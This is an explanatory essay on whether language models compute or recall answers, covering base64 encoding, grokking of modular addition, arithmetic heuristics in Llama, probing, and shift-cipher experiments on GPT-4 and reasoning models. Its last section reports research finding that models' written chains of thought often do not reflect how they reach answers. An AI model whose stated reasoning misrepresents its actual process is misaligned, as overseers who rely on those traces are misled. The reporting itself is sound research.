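In *LLMs Understand Base64* (2024), Florian Hartmann describes sending chatbots the base64 version of "What is 2 + 3?" and getting the right answer. Hartmann reasons that a model must either memorize all the base64 on the internet or learn the rule, and that learning the rule requires far fewer resources. But a model could also memorize a table of pieces smaller than a whole text. The size of that table would depend heavily on what goes into it. An English keyboard has 95 printable characters, counting the space.

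| What the model stores | Entries needed for printable text |
|---|---|
| Whole strings of 130 characters | about 10^257 |
| Blocks of three characters | 95³ = 857,375 |
| A separate table for each of the four output characters | 95 + 95² + 95² + 95 = 18,240 |
| The byte for each character, and the list of 64 output characters | 95 + 64 = 159 |

No computer could hold the first table, but a large language model has room for the second many times over. Each block's output is four characters of six bits each, or three bytes, so a list of all the outputs in a fixed order would take up about 2.6 megabytes. A model that correctly encodes a random string it has never seen might therefore still be looking up the answer, one block at a time.

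Even this model would need a short procedure to split the string after every third character, look up each block and write the results in order. At the other end of the range, the textbook algorithm consists of two small tables with a step in between that regroups the bits. Written multiplication similarly combines memorized products of single digits with a method for determining which product to look up and where to write it.

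For base64, it is therefore more useful to ask which pieces a model has stored and how it combines them than to ask the badly posed question of whether it uses a lookup table or an algorithm.

Smaller pieces take more steps to combine, but a model can learn them from fewer examples. A model that stores whole blocks has to learn each of the 857,375 separately, while one that stores pairs can learn how "Ca" affects the second output character from any of the 95 blocks that begin with "Ca". Substitution (sense 4) could further reduce what the model has to learn. The bytes for C and G end in the same two bits, so the encodings of "Cat" and "Gat", "Q2F0" and "R2F0", differ only in the first character. A model that has learned this regularity can swap one letter for the other when it works out the second character.

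The task is harder for real models than these counts suggest, because their tokens may not line up with the blocks. The same token can then require different outputs depending on where it starts in a block.

### What Base64Bench measured

*Base64Bench*, a test published in October 2025, measured how well models convert text to and from base64 with no tools and no written reasoning. The models had to encode 1,700 texts and decode 1,700. The texts came in 34 types, from common words and web addresses to long random keys, with 50 examples of each.

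Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% of the items exactly right, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 73.7% and GPT-5, at its lowest reasoning setting, with 65.8%. Many of the wrong answers were nearly right. When an answer only had to be 95% similar to the correct one, measured by the number of single-character corrections needed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose to 91.6%.

The smallest models got some common words right but none of the more random strings. A table of frequent fragments would produce the same result, so recall is a good explanation for these models.

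It doesn't work for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On random strings of about 130 characters, the model encoded 42% perfectly and decoded 58% perfectly. Each string has about 44 blocks, and one mistake anywhere spoils it. If the model has the same chance q of getting each block right, and the errors are independent, then

$$q^{44}=0.42,\qquad q=0.42^{1/44}\approx 0.98$$

So the model encoded about 98% of the random blocks correctly. With only 50 strings of this type, the 42% could easily have been 30% or 55%, but q would still be between 97% and 99%. The same calculation gives 98.8% for decoding.

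Longer strings offer a rough check. A model that encodes each block correctly 98% of the time should get about one random string in 200 right at 800 characters, and practically none at 1,700. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly encoded one string of about 800 characters, and no model encoded any of the longest ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also decoded one key of about 1,700 characters, which should happen less than once in a thousand tries at 98.8% accuracy per block. Its errors may cluster in some strings, in which case the assumption that they are independent is slightly wrong.

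These scores rule out a table of whole strings, which couldn't exist anyway. They also rule out a table limited to words and other common fragments, because it wouldn't contain most random blocks. The scores could come from a nearly complete table of blocks, though it would need about 840,000 of the 857,375 entries, or about 234,000 if the random strings contain only letters and digits. They could also come from a procedure that uses smaller tables and occasionally makes errors.

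The model's mistakes could help decide between the remaining explanations. If it has gaps in a table of blocks, it should fail on the same few blocks every time, wherever they appear, and get the rest right. If it has a wrong entry in a table of pairs, it should fail on every block that contains that pair in that position. If it follows the steps but sometimes loses its place, it should get the same block right in one string and wrong in another. Overall accuracy can't distinguish these cases. Another approach is to change the code itself, and shift ciphers already have variants that can be used for this.

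Recent models have little trouble with ordinary decoding. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (October 2026), a Claude model recovered 86 of 87 base64 messages, and a GPT model and a Gemini model each recovered all 87.

### A network that adds by rotating

Researchers can also look for the stored pieces directly by switching off parts of a network or swapping their activity, as Studdiford and Lupyan did with attention heads. The most complete results come from small networks trained on a single task.

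Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible problems.

At first the network memorized the training problems, quickly getting all of them right while doing badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen problems rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Recall can't explain it, since the network had never seen the answers to the other 70% of problems.

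When Nanda and colleagues examined the weights, they found a method based on trigonometry:

1. Turn each number into a point on a circle, described by the cosine and sine of its angle.
2. Combine the two points to get the point for the sum, using the school identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. Score every possible answer by how close its own point is to that of the sum.
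4. Repeat this on five circles and add up the scores.

In symbols, the score of a possible answer is approximately

$$S(c)=\sum_{k}\alpha_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

- a and b are the numbers to add, and c is a possible answer from 0 to 112.
- k is the frequency of a circle: how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go around it. The network in the main experiment used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
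- α_k is the weight that the network gives to that circle.

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Sums above 112 need no special treatment, because a full turn returns to the same point on the circle.

A single circle wouldn't be reliable. On the circle with k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 lands very close to the right one and scores 0.998. But the same wrong answer scores −0.99 when k = 35 and −0.42 when k = 52. If all five circles count equally, the wrong answer scores 1.4 in total and the right answer scores 5.

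The researchers altered the network to check that it used this method. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from its output, its errors grew sharply, and when they removed all five, it did no better than chance. When they kept only those five, it did slightly better than before. They also took 433 of the 512 neurons, units that each output a single number, and replaced their activity with values from simple trigonometric formulas. Accuracy didn't change.

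This is an algorithm by any ordinary standard, but it still relies on stored information. The network has learned where each of the 113 numbers goes on each circle, but it no longer needs a separate entry for each of the 12,769 sums.

The network moved gradually from memorizing answers to calculating them. For about the first 1,400 passes it only memorized. Over the next 8,000 it built the trigonometric method, but its accuracy on unseen problems hardly changed. That accuracy jumped only in the next stage, when the network lost the memorized answers. Nanda and colleagues could follow these changes because they knew which frequencies to look for, and they removed those frequencies at each stage to see how much the network depended on them.

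Training also included weight decay, which constantly pushes the weights to stay small. This favors the general method, which needs smaller weights than memorizing the answers does. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never switched from memorizing to the general method. So although this network learned from examples throughout, it recalled its training examples at first and had stopped doing so by the end.

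Models trained on the same task can learn different mechanisms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that other researchers got different mechanisms for modular addition just by changing the training settings. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), which translates trained transformers into short readable programs, provides a small real-life counterpart to Block's argument. For the task of copying a string in which no pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice, it extracts two different programs. One stores statistics for every sequence of three symbols, which would take 17,576 entries for a 26-letter alphabet. The other has no such table and works entirely by selecting and combining symbols from the string.

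*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) compares a transformer with explicit alternatives on a task that chains two operations. The researchers left each of 49 pairs of operations out of training in turn. A method that copied the answer of the most similar training example got exactly 0% on every missing pair, while the transformer got between 53% and 73% on several of them, so it was clearly doing more than copying its nearest neighbour. But a simple program that worked out a small table for each operation, then tried the tables in combination, got at least 99% on those same pairs, so the transformer could clearly have done better with the same evidence.

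### The bag of heuristics

None of these networks is a general language model. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four general language models, including Llama 3 8B. They gave each model problems such as "226 − 68 =" and had it answer immediately.

Llama 3 8B treats each whole number up to 1,000 as one token, and only 501,501 additions have answers within that range. A model with 8 billion weights might be able to store them all, so the researchers had to look inside it to tell whether it used a lookup table or an algorithm.

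They first replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position in the text. Neurons in the second half of the network then raised the probability of the right answer, and about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to do this.

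Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the most important neurons to a rule that a person can recognize. One neuron, for example, was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even. Each rule has only a small effect on the answer, but together they usually make the correct number the most probable.

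They tested this account first by switching off all the neurons for one rule. Accuracy on the problems that fit the rule fell by 29% on average, from 95%, and it fell less on problems that didn't fit. Then, for each problem, they switched off neurons belonging to several of the rules that applied to it. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the models, switching off 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy almost to zero.

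In a sample of 100 problems, the ones Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, so a shortage of rules wasn't the reason for its errors. But the matching neurons on the problems it got wrong gave slightly less support to the correct number.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers. Each rule alone fits the surface-cue sense of pattern matching (sense 3) fairly well, but the combination is harder to classify. Suppose one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 159 and another raises the scores of numbers that end in 8. Neither rule alone gives the answer to 226 − 68, but 158 is the only number that fits both. The trigonometric network also adds up scores that would often be misleading individually. They are arranged so that the right answer always gets the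 highest total, which doesn't always happen in Llama.

The bag may also have more order than the researchers could see, since they chose the categories themselves, as they acknowledge. Earlier researchers missed order in small networks. They thought that networks trained to multiply with remainders used a messier method than those trained to add, because every frequency seemed to be involved. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the mess to the analysis, which used a mathematical tool suited to addition. A tool suited to multiplication reveals that the multiplication network also has a tidy method, which turns multiplication into addition.

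The trick works like logarithms. When the successive powers of 3 are divided by 7, the remainders are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 4, we find them in second and fourth place on this list, add the positions to get 6, and look up the sixth remainder, which is 1. This is correct, since 2 × 4 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

Still, Llama makes errors that an exact method hidden in its neurons wouldn't make. The better reason for caution is that the experiment covers one narrow way of doing arithmetic. The models received each number as a single token, so they couldn't work digit by digit as people do, and Nikankin and colleagues think a model with one token per digit might give a different result. The models also couldn't write out steps. They had only ordinary pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning does to such a bag of rules.

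### Present but unused

Finding a familiar quantity inside a network is often the most persuasive evidence that it runs a familiar algorithm, but it isn't proof. For instance, finding the carried digits inside a network that does long addition suggests that it carries. Researchers usually look for these quantities with a probe, a simple formula they fit to the network's activations to see whether they can read a quantity from them.

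But information can be present without affecting the result. A visitor to a kitchen can work out from the clock how long a cake has been in the oven, but the cook may be going by the smell. To find out whether the cook uses the clock, the visitor would have to interfere, for example by secretly moving the clock forward and seeing whether the cake comes out early.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, ran this kind of test on a task with a known formula. They trained three transformers from scratch to find one digit of a number written in another base:

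$$y=\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^{D}}\right\rfloor \bmod B$$

- N is the number, from 0 to 999, and B is the base, from 2 to 30.
- D is the position of the digit, counting from 0 at the right.
- y is the digit.

For example, 255 in base 16 has two digits, both worth 15, since 15 × 16 + 15 = 255. To get the left digit from the formula, we divide 255 by 16¹ to get 15.94, round down to 15, and take the remainder after dividing by 16, which is still 15. The networks averaged 99.83% on combinations of numbers and bases they hadn't seen in training.

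The probes seemed to show them following these steps. A probe at the position where the network reads D recovered B^D perfectly and N/B^D almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.96. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. A probe applied to the raw values of N, B and D scored only 0.25 for B^D and 0.50 for N/B^D.

Darade and Thorat had already cast doubt on this reading by applying the same probes to networks with random starting weights, before any training. The probes could often recover the quantities nearly as well. An untrained network can't have learned a method, but its random weights still mix the inputs together in hundreds of different ways, and a probe can often find a weighted sum of these mixtures that tracks the quantity it is fitted to.

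The decisive test replaced the activity that the final positions, where the network writes its answer, could read from the position that holds D. If they were reading N/B^D from there, activity from a problem with a different N or a different B should change the answer. In both cases, the networks still gave the original answer 100% of the time. When the replacement came from a problem that differed only in D, they gave that problem's answer 99.84% of the time. So the final positions were reading which digit to find from that position, but not the number or the base, even though a probe could find both there.

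Blocking the connection supported the same conclusion. Cutting it in all ten layers reduced accuracy to 32%, so the networks needed it, but cutting it in only the last six left accuracy at 99.75%. The necessary information passed through early, and the connection mattered least in the later layers, where training had done most to make the quotient easier to read.

Darade and Thorat then removed attention connections until only about a fifth of the candidates remained. The reduced networks still got 93.4% right. In these networks, N, B and D followed mostly separate paths and were combined only at the positions where the network outputs the answer. The researchers didn't work out how those positions combine the three. Something like division may well happen there, but it doesn't happen where the probes had detected it.

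## Shift ciphers: separating memory, probability and step-by-step work

A right answer can come from a procedure, from memory or from a good guess at what people usually write. On most tasks these are hard to tell apart, because familiar problems also tend to be easy and to have ordinary-looking answers. Shift ciphers let researchers separately vary how familiar a problem is, how difficult it is and how ordinary its answer looks.

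### What each explanation predicts

A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet and starts again at A after Z. With a shift of three, called rot-3 (short for "rotate"), CAT becomes FDW. Decoding moves each letter back:

$$p=(c-k)\bmod 26$$

- c is the encoded letter, numbered from 0 for A to 25 for Z.
- k is the size of the shift.
- p is the original letter. For F in rot-3, 5 − 3 = 2, which is C.

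If the model decodes by counting along the alphabet, the difficulty depends on the shift, k. A model that counts in the shorter direction can decode rot-25 by moving each letter one place forward instead of 25 back, so it moves each letter by the smaller of k and 26 − k places. Rot-13 is then the hardest shift, at 13 places.

Rot-13 is also the most familiar shift, because people on internet forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) estimates that it is about 60 times as common online as rot-2 and over 100 times as common as rot-12. If memory helps, accuracy should therefore jump at rot-13, where counting should be least accurate.

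Finally, any string of letters can be the answer. The rule works the same way for "mariner" and "xcbrouw", so a model that follows it should decode both equally well.

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) works out the results each way of decoding would produce.

| How the model decodes | Accuracy from rot-1 to rot-25 | Common words against nonsense |
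|---|---|---|
| Exact procedure | 100% throughout | No difference |
| Procedure with slips, always moving back | Falls all the way | No difference |
| Procedure with slips, taking the shorter way | Falls towards rot-13, then rises again | No difference |
| Memory of ciphers seen in training | High at rot-13, low at rare shifts | Not the main effect |
| Preference for probable text | No particular shape | Common words do much better |

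Suppose a model makes each one-place move correctly 99% of the time. If it shifts each letter in whichever direction takes fewer moves, it will correctly decode 93% of seven-letter words at rot-1, 43% at rot-12, 40% at rot-13 and 93% at rot-25. If it only moves backward, its accuracy at rot-25 will be 17%.

A model could also decode without counting, by memorizing a table of which letter maps to which under each shift. The 25 shifts need only 25 × 26 = 650 letter pairs, which any language model has room to store. As with base64, perfect decoding of random strings would rule out reliance on memorized words but not on memorized letter pairs. Errors are more informative, because there is no obvious reason why gaps in a memorized table would depend on the distance between letters.

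### GPT-4 on letters and on numbers

McCoy and colleagues first tested GPT-4 on whole sentences in rot-13, without written steps. It decoded 51% of ordinary sentences from a news site but only 13% of improbable ones. The researchers had made the improbable sentences by replacing some words and then shuffling all but the first and last. On rarer shifts, GPT-4 often gave fluent but wrong answers. For example, it decoded the rot-12 version of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

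Tokenization is a poor explanation for the errors here, although it hides the letters of words like "strawberry" from the model. In a separate test, GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words that it receives as single tokens.

Prabhakar and colleagues moved to single words and added a chain of thought. They built seven-letter strings, each made of two tokens, and sorted them into five groups by the probability GPT-2 assigned them. The most probable group contained words like "mariner", "shrines" and "paywall", and the least probable contained strings like "xcbrouw". They tested GPT-4 on 100 strings from each group at all 25 shifts.

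GPT-4 got nothing right at most shifts when it had to answer at once, and averaged 32% when it decoded one letter at a time and wrote each letter down. It was almost perfect on the same task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic. An exact procedure would have scored 100% on letters too.

The curve for letters combined several of the predicted shapes. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, jumped at rot-13, and recovered between rot-20 and rot-25. It was also higher for common words. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends. In another version, GPT-4 received the number of every letter and had to convert each letter to its number, subtract the shift, and convert the result back to a letter. This improved accuracy, which still peaked at rot-13.

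To check that the effects were separate, Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to GPT-4's results:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,a+\beta_2\,b+\beta_3\,f_k+\beta_4\,k+\beta_5\min(k,\,26-k)$$

- P is the chance that GPT-4 decodes the word correctly.
- a and b are the log probabilities of the answer and of the encoded text.
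- f_k is how often shift k appears in a large sample of web text.
- The β's are numbers chosen to fit the results, and each measures the effect of one factor when the others stay the same.

Every factor except the probability of the encoded text had a clear effect. But the evidence for memory comes mainly from rot-13, because the other common shifts, rot-1 and rot-3, are also easy.

Many of GPT-4's errors came from shifting letters in the wrong direction. In rot-20, U stands for A, which is 20 places back or 6 places forward. A model that confuses the two directions may move 6 places back and write O. For shifts from 20 to 23, the letters GPT-4 wrote most often matched either the correct shift or the same shift in the opposite direction. This mistake can't affect rot-13, because moving 13 places in either direction gives the same letter. That could be another reason for the peak at rot-13,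 besides memory, but the letters GPT-4 wrote suggest it wasn't the main one.

### From STAZ to STAY

Prabhakar and colleagues compared the letters GPT-4 wrote in its chain of thought with the word it then gave as its answer. The table shows how many words out of 100 fell into each case.

| Written letters | Final answer | Rot-4, common | Rot-4, nonsense | Rot-13, common | Rot-13, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
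| All right | Right | 19 | 7 | 15 | 7 |
| All right | Wrong | 7 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Some wrong | Right | 34 | 1 | 55 | 19 |
| Some wrong | Wrong | 40 | 78 | 29 | 65 |

On rot-13, GPT-4 gave the correct answer for 70% of common words and 26% of nonsense strings. Before combining the letters into a final answer, it had written all seven correctly in 16 out of 100 cases for both types. The whole difference arose when it combined them.

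The same goes for the peak at rot-13. The letters GPT-4 wrote out were right less often at rot-13 than at rot-4, as we would expect from a step-by-step procedure that sometimes makes mistakes, but its final answers were right more often. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could get a rot-13 answer either from the letters it had written or directly from the encoded word by memory, and that memory could give the right answer even when the written letters contained mistakes. At rot-4, it may have had only the letters to work from.

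They illustrate the effect of probability with a made-up example. If the chain of thought gives S, T, A and Z, the answer should be STAZ, but a model may write STAY because it is a word. This corrects the answer if the Z was a mistake, but makes it wrong if the message really was STAZ.

If 16% of seven-letter words are entirely right, and each letter has the same independent chance of being right, then about 77% of letters are right, or five or six per word. That is often enough to guess a real word such as "mariner", but it doesn't help much with a nonword such as "xcbrouw".

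McCoy and colleagues had predicted this using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{code})\;\propto\;P(\text{code}\mid\text{answer})\;P(\text{answer})$$

The left side is the probability of an answer given the encoded text, and ∝ means "is proportional to". For an exact decoder, P(code | answer) is zero for every answer but one, so how common the answer is makes no difference. A model that is slightly unsure gives several answers some chance. Suppose the evidence favours STAZ over STAY by 20 to 1, but STAY is 1,000 times as common in text. Then STAY is 50 times as probable as STAZ. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave roughly as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does it.

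This preference resembles reliance on surface cues (sense 3), because the right answer usually looks like English, but the cue misleads when the message is nonsense. However, GPT-4 combined the cue with letters it had worked out, so the preference doesn't quite fit sense 3. It doesn't quite fit the other narrower senses of pattern matching either.

Working step by step helped only when GPT-4 wrote down the decoded letters. Prabhakar and colleagues told it to go through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each letter, and in one version they also asked it to think of the letter without writing it. Its accuracy dropped to about what it had been with no steps, so extra time and the right format weren't enough. Putting many mistakes into the prompt's worked example hardly affected its accuracy. The example seems to have shown GPT-4 how to lay out the steps, while the knowledge of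 the alphabet came from its training.

### The same tests after reinforcement learning

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the earlier tests on o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning and released in September 2024.

Earlier models were much better at some familiar tasks than at equally simple unfamiliar ones. For example, GPT-4 could convert 328 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit (multiply by 9/5 and add 32) but failed when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31. On five such pairs of tasks, o1-preview did about equally well on both versions. On one pair, it scored 100% when making acronyms from the first letters of words, the common version, and 99.9% when using the second letters.

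Scores this close to 100% can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. They gave o1-preview lists of words that all began with *i*, and it sorted them into alphabetical order much better than into reverse order. It decoded rot-12 as well as rot-13 when the answers were ordinary sentences, but did worse on rot-12 when they were less probable. (Rot-12 also allows mistakes of direction, which rot-13 doesn't, so familiarity may not explain all of that difference.)

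Answer probability still had a large effect. On shift ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. GPT-4's ranged from 13% to 51%. o1-preview was therefore far more accurate throughout, but the gap between probable and improbable answers was no smaller. o1-preview also tended to write longer chains of thought for improbable answers, on this task and three others.

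Familiarity mattered much less in o1-preview, which was trained with RL, than in GPT-4, but probability mattered about as much. We can't credit the whole change to RL, because the models differ in other ways and GPT-4 took these tests without written steps. But the pattern makes sense, because RL rewards right answers and most problems that developers use have sensible answers. A preference for sensible answers would seldom lose a reward, so training would do little to remove it. McCoy and colleagues suggest that this preference might affect the writing of each token, and also the choice between lines of thought, if a model favours the line that leads to a more plausible result.

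*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) found both effects in GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model without this kind of reasoning training. With the letters written out, GPT-4o decoded 100% of real words at rot-3, 80% at rot-6 and 68% at rot-9. For nonsense words, it decoded 28%, 40% and 32%.

They also asked GPT-4o to write out the full table of letters for a shift and then give the encoded or decoded text at once. The tables were almost always correct. For real words, the text was right in 80% of cases at rot-3, but in only 10% at rot-6 and 2% at rot-9. Even with a correct table in its context, GPT-4o often failed to apply it to a dozen letters without writing down each step.

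Reasoning models had trouble with nonsense too. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, often doubted its own decoding because the result wasn't English, and ran out of tokens before answering. Musawi and Lu could test DeepSeek-R1 on only one string, "rakibo zlmqwe". It decoded the encoded version correctly, after similar doubts. Asked to encode the string with a shift of three, it failed all five times, although the letters in its chain of thought were correct. One attempt gave "udnler copthz" instead of "udnler coptzh", and four of the five mistakes swapped neighbouring letters in this way. One string is too little to measure anything, but these are the same kind of failure as STAZ and STAY, in a model trained with RL.

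Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, ran a larger repeat, using the most probable words from the original experiment at all 25 shifts. With an ordinary request to think step by step, the scores were:

| Model | Accuracy over all 25 shifts |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 80% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 80% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 94% |
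| o3-mini, high effort | 98% |

The last three rows are reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. At high effort, o3-mini made only 10 mistakes on 625 words, which leaves almost no room for an accuracy peak at rot-13. GPT-4o often misplaced S and T in the alphabet when it decoded rot-10. Because this error recurs on the same letters, it looks more like a wrong entry in a small table than a random slip.

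Chen and colleagues used only probable words, so their results don't show whether a preference for such words still matters. *CipherBank* (2025), a test of harder ciphers, hints that it might. It reports that models often got people's names wrong, and names are harder to guess from context than ordinary words. All these repeats used models from early 2025 or before, so the size of the effect in the best models of late 2026 is unknown.

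### A cipher with the rule left out

In each of these experiments, the model was given the rule to apply. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it presented a harder problem in which o1-preview had to find the rule itself. The prompt contained one example, "oyfjdnisdr rtqwainr acxz mynzbhhx" for "Think step by step", and a longer message to decode in the same way.

OpenAI published the whole chain of thought. The model counted letters and noticed that each encoded word was twice as long as the original, so each pair of letters probably stood for one. It tried taking every other letter, looking for an anagram, and adding and subtracting the letters' positions in the alphabet. For the first pair, O is 15, Y is 25 and the answer is T, which is 20. The sum is 40 and the difference is 10, so neither worked. Then it tried the average:

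$$\frac{15+25}{2}=20$$

It tested this rule on the other 14 pairs in the example, and the rule fitted them all. A wrong rule that picked letters at random would match all 15 pairs about once in 26^15 tries, so the match was very unlikely to be a coincidence.

The message was "There are three R's in strawberry". While decoding the last word, the model counted 22 letters, found one left over when it divided them into pairs, then recounted and got 20.

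Neither recall nor substitution from the example would have been enough. Only eight of the message's 27 pairs of letters also appear in the example. A model that substituted only those eight would have got ST???B???Y for the last word and no letters for "are" or "in". The averaging rule works for every pair with a whole-number average, including pairs that aren't in the example.

One published success is good evidence that a model can do something at least once, but it doesn't show how often, since OpenAI chose which problems to present and didn't say how many attempts each had taken. It also doesn't show that reinforcement learning created the ability, because a base model might occasionally find the same rule, and similar puzzles may have been in the training text. The answer was also an ordinary English sentence, so the model's tendency to produce probable text favored the correct answer.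 A fairer test would use many invented rules and include some nonsense messages.

### An offset that shouldn't work

The rarity of a shift cipher doesn't always predict how well models decode it. The Unicode standard gives every character a number, such as 97 for "a". *Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?*, a blog post from March 2025, describes a cipher that adds a fixed offset to these numbers, so that large offsets turn English into unfamiliar symbols. The post tested whether models could decode six messages at each offset without being told the offset or writing out any steps.

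Claude 3.7 Sonnet could work out small offsets and decode the messages at once. Its success rate fell as the offset moved away from zero, as we would expect if it had learned only the offsets in its training text. But it was nearly perfect at an offset of 118,784, which turns the letters into Byzantine musical symbols.

The author found a partial clue in how software splits these symbols into tokens. In one of OpenAI's public tokenizers, the symbol for every letter except *m* becomes three tokens. The first two are always the same, and the number of the third goes up by one with each letter. A network could ignore the first two tokens and learn a simple mapping from the third. But token numbers aren't part of a model's input, Claude's tokenizer isn't public, and nobody has explained why a model would learn this mapping. The author suggests that the mapping may draw on parts of the network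 that serve other tasks.

Claude seems unlikely to have relied on memory of this particular cipher, but the result isn't evidence of a general procedure either, since Claude failed when the offset was only one or two larger. The result is mainly a reason to be careful when guessing what is familiar to a model, because two ciphers that look equally strange to a person can be very different once the text is in tokens.

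### Which strings are covered

Coverage is the set of inputs that a learner can reach by swapping fragments that behaved alike in training. It helps identify more exactly which strings should be hard. Chang and colleagues define it for fragments at fixed positions. In a shift cipher, each output letter depends on one input letter, so a learner with enough examples can swap the other letters freely. A new string is then covered if each of its letters has appeared in the same position in training.

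Suppose Q never comes first in the training strings. No swap can show what Q becomes in first place, even if the learner has decoded it a thousand times in second place. The learner would have to know that the same rule applies in every position, and it can't learn that from substitution alone.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, found a failure of this kind. They trained models from scratch to apply rot-13 to short strings, or to move each letter one place to the left, and to write out the intermediate steps. The models got every string right when the strings resembled the training data. They got none right when the test strings put familiar letters in new positions, as in BCDA after training on ABCD. They also failed completely on letters they had never seen, and models trained only on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or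 five letters.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Substitution does seem to describe what their models do. But these models were trained only on artificial strings, often of a single length, and had no chance to learn that a B is the same letter in every position. They quickly learned a new operation when a very small share of examples of it was added to their training data. The researchers saw similar trends when they fine-tuned two ordinary language models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, on the same kind of data. None of this training rewarded the models for right answers, so the results are only weak evidence about RL.

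A model trained on the internet has seen every letter in every position, and web pages that print rot-13 text would put "xcbrouw" well within coverage. Yet GPT-4 got only 26% of such strings right. Coverage sets the limit of what substitution can reach. It can't explain why GPT-4 did so much better on some covered strings than on others, but the probability of the answer can.

### Whether the written steps produce the answer

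Correct steps and correct answers don't always occur together. Zhao and colleagues trained some models to apply rot-13 and then change the letters' positions, and tested them on the same operations in reverse order. The models wrongly wrote the steps in the order they had learned, but always got the right answer because the order doesn't affect the result. Other models were tested on applying one operation twice, which they had never seen in training. They wrote correct steps but almost always gave a wrong answer.

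Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) collects evidence that this problem is general. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct chains of thought with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task didn't suffer. Models that the laboratory trained only on correct chains still sometimes wrote invalid ones before a correct answer. In 2024, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. Another group reported in 2025 that 30% to 60% of the steps written by open reasoning models had very little effect on their answers to mathematics questions, and that cutting half the steps barely reduced accuracy.

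The result with dots is compatible with the experiment in which asterisks made GPT-4's chain of thought useless. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that the models that benefited from dots had been trained specifically to use them. A network can learn to use the extra computation that filler makes possible, but GPT-4 hadn't learned to.

The other findings are also consistent with a chain of thought being useful without being an accurate record. Even if 30% to 60% of the steps have little effect, the rest have more. People's rough work also contains repetition, abandoned ideas and checks that find nothing, and much of it could be deleted without changing the result. But the studies do undermine reading a chain of thought as a report of how the model got its answer. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that reinforcement learning probably doesn't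 encourage accurate reports, which fits a reward that depends only on the final answer.

Kambhampati hypothesizes that reasoning models do "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the written steps work like words a person mumbles to jog their memory. The steps' meaning hardly matters, as long as they make a good answer more likely. Kambhampati thinks this also explains why the models improve fastest in mathematics and programming, where developers can check the results and so train on many examples of successful steps.

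Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees, and told Quanta that the company's model reasons as a person would. Bubeck pointed to its chain of thought for the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry that the model solved in May 2026. But OpenAI released only a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Readers can use it to check whether the argument is sound, but not to tell which of the original steps the model needed. Bubeck also dismisses some of the older negative results as the product of a training quirk that OpenAI's models no longer have.

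The cipher results let us test the memory-jogging idea on at least one model, GPT-4. If the content of the steps hardly mattered, GPT-4 should have done about as well after wrong letters as after right ones. It came fairly close for common words at rot-13, answering correctly after 15 of 16 correct chains of steps and 55 of 84 faulty ones. But for nonsense strings at rot-4, where neither memory nor a good guess could help much, it answered correctly after 7 of 21 correct chains and only 1 of 79 faulty ones.

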